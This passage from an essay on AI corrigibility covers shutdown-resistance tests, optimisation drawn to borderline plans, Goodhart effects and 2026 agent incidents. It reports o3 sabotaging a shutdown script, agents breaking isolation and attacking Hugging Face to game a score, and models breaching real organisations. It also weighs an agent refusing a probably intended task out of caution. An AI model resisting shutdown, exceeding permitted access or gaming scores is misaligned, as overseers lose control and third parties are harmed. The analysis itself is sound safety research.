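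The experiment is also weak evidence about what a model would learn from training, because the models were following a description they had just read. Other tests measure single parts of corrigibility. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This test measured resistance to shutdown, but not whether the same model would also hide its mistakes or ignore other corrections.

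Nina Panickssery and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of Llama 2, an open language model, that made it more or less likely to choose corrigible answers to multiple-choice questions. They found a separate direction for what they called survival instinct. If a model represents corrigibility as one trait, pushing it towards corrigible answers should also weaken its survival instinct and make it more open about its own faults. If the push changed only its answers to the original questions, that would suggest the direction represents something much narrower.

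There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether models learn corrigibility as one trait. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a model on some parts of corrigibility and then measures all the others. The studies of bad advice and insecure code suggest that a trait can spread beyond the behavior a model was trained on, but they don't show whether corrigibility would.

AI companies have to decide which parts of corrigibility to train for before anyone knows whether one simple idea generates them all. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them not to undermine legitimate human oversight, for example by deceiving their overseers or resisting shutdown and retraining. But it lets them refuse work they consider seriously unethical, as a conscientious objector would. Harms's purely corrigible AI would repeatedly warn its principal about an order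 to build a bioweapon, then build it. Anthropic asks its models to accept shutdown but not to obey every order, so they could help to test whether training can separate the two. If a model that learned to refuse unethical orders also became more likely to resist shutdown, that would be evidence that obedience and acceptance of shutdown belong to one trait, and it would be a serious problem for Anthropic's approach.

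## Whether an agent that optimises is drawn to the boundary

A child learning colour words doesn't choose which colours she sees. If she rarely sees teal, it hardly matters that she can't say whether it is green or blue. An AI agent chooses its actions, so it partly chooses which cases it meets. Even if hard cases make up only 1% of its options, it could choose them most of the time. This is the main way corrigibility differs from colours, furniture and species.

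Suppose an AI scores 1,000 plans for a task and carries out the highest-scoring one. Ten of the plans are borderline cases of corrigibility, and the other 990 are clearly acceptable. The scores of the clearly acceptable plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores of the borderline plans follow the same curve, the AI picks a borderline plan 1 time in 100, which is their share of the plans. If their mean score is 2 instead, it picks one about two times in three.

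A wider search strengthens this effect, even if borderline plans remain 1% of the total:

| Plans compared | Borderline plans among them | Chance that a borderline plan wins, equal means | Chance that a borderline plan wins, borderline mean of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 67% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 97% |

How much an agent's hard cases matter depends not just on how many there are, but also on whether unclear actions tend to score better than clear ones and how many options the agent compares.

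Whether an AI writing the manager's briefing is drawn to the boundary depends on its goal. An AI that wants to stay on the project does better with a page that steers him. If its training has ruled out obvious manipulation, its best remaining option is the most slanted page that still passes as information. An AI with no stake in his decision would write such a page only by accident, unless its training rewarded slanted pages. That would happen if its developers trained it on readers' ratings and readers gave higher ratings to pages that left them feeling sure.

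### Extreme solutions and near neighbours

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people start aiming at it. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write unnecessary lines. Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's curse" for the combination of this law with a statistical effect, in which the option with the highest estimate is usually one we have overestimated.

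A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let $V$ be how well a plan really respects the principal's control, and let $U = V + X$ be the AI's learned estimate of this, where $X$ is the error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and follow the same bell curve around 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

A plan with an estimate of 6 is therefore worth 3 on average, and the other 3 is error. The harder the AI searches for plans that look corrigible, the larger the errors in the plans it finds. Adversarial examples show how large such errors can be in cases that are clear to people.

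In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky argues that the highest-scoring solution to a problem usually lies at some weird extreme. His example is an early proposal to give AIs the goal of making people smile. The number of smiles is largest when each one is as small as possible, so a powerful AI might fill space with microscopic smiling faces. He adds that an AI that maximises the number will tend towards extreme smiles systematically, whereas mere ambiguity in the word "smile" would only sometimes produce an odd kind, by bad luck.

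The "edge" in his title is the edge of the range of possible solutions, not the edge of a concept. A microscopic face, for example, is clearly not a happy person. An AI under strong optimisation pressure may therefore skip the borderline cases and choose something clearly wrong that its learned concept fails to exclude. Making the concept sharp would not prevent this, because an exact boundary can still be in the wrong place.

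Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the point with an AI that its programmers built to make people happy. It plans to give people heroin, so they add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, then to designing a drug that isn't on their list, then to paying people to administer heroin. Each ban is clear, and each time the AI moves to the closest option that the bans don't cover.

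According to the article, we should expect this when an AI searches for whatever brings about a result, when its options are too varied to list, and when the programmers can't specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. If we forbid an AI to play in the centre square, it can't find a square that is almost the centre, because there are only nine squares and we can check them all.

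In a comment on the article, Christiano agreed with the reasoning but took it as an argument against one kind of design. He thought an AI that maximises something while avoiding a list of bad methods was so obviously doomed that sensible people wouldn't build one. Yudkowsky replied that their real disagreement was probably over whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich range of options. He expected even the AIs Christiano favoured, which choose actions their overseer would approve of, to do so at some stage.

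Harms's proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal would remove one source of pressure, because an AI with no other goal gains nothing by being slightly less corrigible. But it would still search for the most corrigible action by its own measure, so it would tend to exploit any flaw in that measure, as happened with his formula for power.

### Caution in place of a sharp line

A defender of corrigibility can reasonably reply that a corrigible AI is cautious by definition. When it can't tell whether an action would respect its principal's control, it treats the doubt as a reason to ask or hold back. It then doesn't need to know exactly where the line is, just as a walker in fog can keep away from a cliff without knowing where the edge is. Arbital similarly recommends that an AI stay within conservative categories of approved actions instead of treating everything that isn't banned as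 allowed.

In Harms's stories, Prince asks Cora for pictures of cats, and it occurs to her that she could draw more of them if she built a factory. She rejects the idea as outside what he asked for, and after a few hours she checks whether he wanted her to stop. Prince also gets drunk on Friday nights, which Cora thinks is bad for him. She could secretly drug him to change the habit, and she expects that he would be glad afterwards, even if he found out. It is hard to say whether that would wrong him, and Cora doesn't try to settle the question. Because the plan might be manipulation, she explains her concerns to him instead, and he ignores her advice.

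In the model with 1,000 plans, caution is a penalty subtracted from the score of each borderline plan. If borderline plans score 2 points higher on average, a penalty of 2 cancels their advantage, and the agent again picks one of them 1 time in 100. With a penalty of 3, it picks one about 1 time in 4,000.

This works only if the AI can tell which plans are unclear. Suppose it recognises nine of the ten borderline plans and rules them out, but mistakes the tenth for a clear one. That plan still comes first about one time in eight, although it is only one of almost a thousand. Ruling out 90% of the borderline plans therefore removes much less than 90% of the problem.

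An AI could compensate by distrusting its best-looking options. *All I know is Goodhart* takes the optimistic view that AI designers can reduce or even remove the Goodhart effect by using everything they know about their own uncertainty. A commenter on one of Christiano's essays suggests that an AI should rate each plan near the worst it could plausibly be, and be more pessimistic the more plans it has compared. If 10 plans are equally good and the AI's estimates have a standard error of 1, the plan that looks best is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and with 1,000 plans by about 3.2. These numbers assume the errors follow a bell curve, but the commenter expects large errors to be more common than that.

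The zone of caution also has a fuzzy edge, since it is often unclear whether a case is unclear enough to ask about. This is the higher-order vagueness that troubled philosophers studying the paradox of the heap, but it does less harm here, because an AI that puts the outer edge slightly too far out only asks an unnecessary question. When Prince complains that Cora keeps bothering him about trivial things, she asks for a few minutes to find out how quiet he wants her to be, and they arrange to discuss it again later. How often to interrupt someone is mostly a matter of degree, and the principal can adjust it more easily than the meaning of "manipulate".

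But most people would rather not answer many questions, and companies want agents that finish their work unaided. Both preferences will tend to shrink the zone, and if it shrinks too far, the AI will stop asking about some cases that matter.

Asking a question can also influence the person who answers it. If the AI asks the manager whether cost or reliability should come first in his briefing, he may conclude that those are the two things to consider. Holding back can have effects too. When a journalist corners Cora in the street, she realises that even standing still and saying nothing would leave an impression that Prince might not be able to undo. She gives polite, vague answers and hurries home to tell him.

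Caution is therefore a strong answer for actions that an AI can postpone or reverse, such as deleting files or building a factory. It is a weaker answer in the persuasion cases, where the principal has asked for help forming a view and every option, including asking him a question, will affect the view he forms.

### Whether a nearly corrigible AI improves

No developer will put the boundary of corrigibility in exactly the right place, so what happens after a near miss matters a great deal. In a 2017 essay, also called *Corrigibility*, Christiano argued that an AI that is nearly corrigible tends to become more so. An AI that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. When it helps to build its successor, it will therefore try to give the successor the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version. Christiano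 called the set of AIs that improve in this way a broad "basin of attraction". He compared these AIs to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, and an AI whose values must be exactly right to someone walking along a balance beam.

He also thought an AI wouldn't need a very accurate picture of people to stay in the basin. If it is considering an action because the action would mislead its overseer, it should easily predict that the overseer would object. That seems right for the copying job that an AI hides from an engineer, but it doesn't help with Armstrong's charity lesson, which the valet doesn't choose in order to mislead anyone.

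Christiano himself had no doubt that some small changes to an AI's mind would take it out of the basin, and he said that corrigibility learned from training can't protect against failures of that training. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that corrigibility is a clean concept that people can state in advance and that also plays an important part in analysing AI systems. His optimism didn't depend on this being true, because he expected AIs to learn corrigible reasoning under human supervision.

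Wei Dai questioned whether the basin leads to a safe result. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he points out that an overseer's preferences may be distorted. The overseer might give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to listen to arguments against his moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with him. An AI that converges on his preferences will converge on these distortions too. To conclude that the result is safe, we would have to assume that people's values also correct themselves over time. But if they do, other approaches can rely on the same process, and corrigibility loses much of its advantage.

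One reader answered that corrigibility at least keeps mistaken values from becoming permanent. Wei Dai doubted this, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear objections can use a corrigible AI to make his mistakes permanent. Another reader wondered whether people and AIs that keep influencing each other could reach a future that people today would find terrible, through steps that everyone approved of at the time. This has the structure of the sorites paradox, since a principal who objects only to large changes can accept many small ones, and by the end he may have changed so much that he would no longer object.

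Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, criticised the idea on engineering grounds in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025). He imagines building a new kind of cargo ship that we can test only on a lake. We would soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and to prepare for that we need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. If we fixed only the faults that appeared on the lake, we would run out of visible faults long before the ship was safe.

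He thinks the same will happen with AI. Researchers can test a system before it has much power or experience, but not what it will want after it has run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own habits. When they find bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to add training examples against it, but then they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the system to pass the test. Help from the AI doesn't solve this, because the AI is also guessing how it will change.

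A commenter asked why an AI couldn't go through a stage where it has begun to run into a problem but is still willing to report it. Gillen agreed that it could, though he expected most changes in an AI's motives to be quick, as when a person examines a habit and immediately sees that he doesn't endorse it. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change habits, and that people who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen accepted that religion was a decent analogy and that overseers might sometimes intervene in time. Neither of them had evidence from AI systems about how quickly such changes would happen.

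Gillen concludes that patching visible faults is almost certain to fail, based on imagining how many hidden flaws could pass every test. He admits that people who look for flaws may overestimate the risk, but he had already persuaded Harms of much of his case. Harms now says that the basin image works in some ways but hides a serious difficulty. Two AIs can be similarly corrigible in behaviour yet work very differently inside, so a small improvement in behaviour might require an almost entirely new design, and a large redesign could land outside the basin. Harms also expects researchers to run out of visible faults to fix long before an AI is reliably corrigible, unless they develop a much better theory of how minds work.

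Gillen's argument doesn't depend on corrigibility being fuzzy. In a debate with Harms on the podcast Doom Debates, he called corrigibility a really good target and said he objected to the way Harms proposed to reach it. The two sides of the basin dispute could agree about every hard case and still disagree about whether to attempt the project. But hard cases do make near misses harder to correct, because a principal can report an error only if he notices it, and the manager can't see the facts that the AI left out of his briefing.

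### The incidents of 2026

The best-known failures of AI agents in 2026 were not borderline, though we might expect them to be if optimisation mainly drew agents towards borderline cases. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a security test in which they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

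The attack on Hugging Face was a break-in at an organisation that had never agreed to take part, and informed people agree that this was a clear breach of what the agents' principals wanted. It looks more like a case of Goodhart's law than a dispute over the meaning of a word, since the agents were optimising for the score.

It is less clear what the agents knew. In a badly configured test, a model might mistake a real organisation for part of the exercise. The case would then be hard only because the model lacked a fact, and the model would have been more careless than disloyal. That explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's, where agents also communicated in ways the test was meant to prevent.

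These incidents are also a biased sample. Companies investigate break-ins because somebody notices the damage, but a slightly slanted briefing goes unreported. We can therefore learn from the incidents that agents commit clear breaches, but not how often they exploit unclear cases.

In 2024, Harms described how a corrigible agent should behave in a similar situation. Prince sets Cora an automated hacking test, but the machine she is meant to break into doesn't respond, and she suspects he set it up wrong. She could finish by going through another machine that nobody told her to attack, but she can't reach Prince to ask. She thinks there is an 80% chance that he planned this to see whether she would find the creative solution, and she doesn't expect any harm from trying it. She still doesn't try it, and submits a report of her doubts instead of the answer.

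To be this cautious, Cora must treat crossing a line by mistake as more than four times as bad as missing the solution, even when she expects no damage. If going ahead has a value of 1 when Prince intended it and $-c$ when he didn't, the expected value is $0.8 - 0.2c$, which is negative only when $c$ is greater than 4.

Harms put this story among the downsides of corrigibility, because Prince may have wanted the creative answer and didn't get it. An automated test would probably record Cora's report as a failure. A developer who kept whichever models passed the most tests would then select against the caution that is supposed to make a sharp boundary unnecessary.
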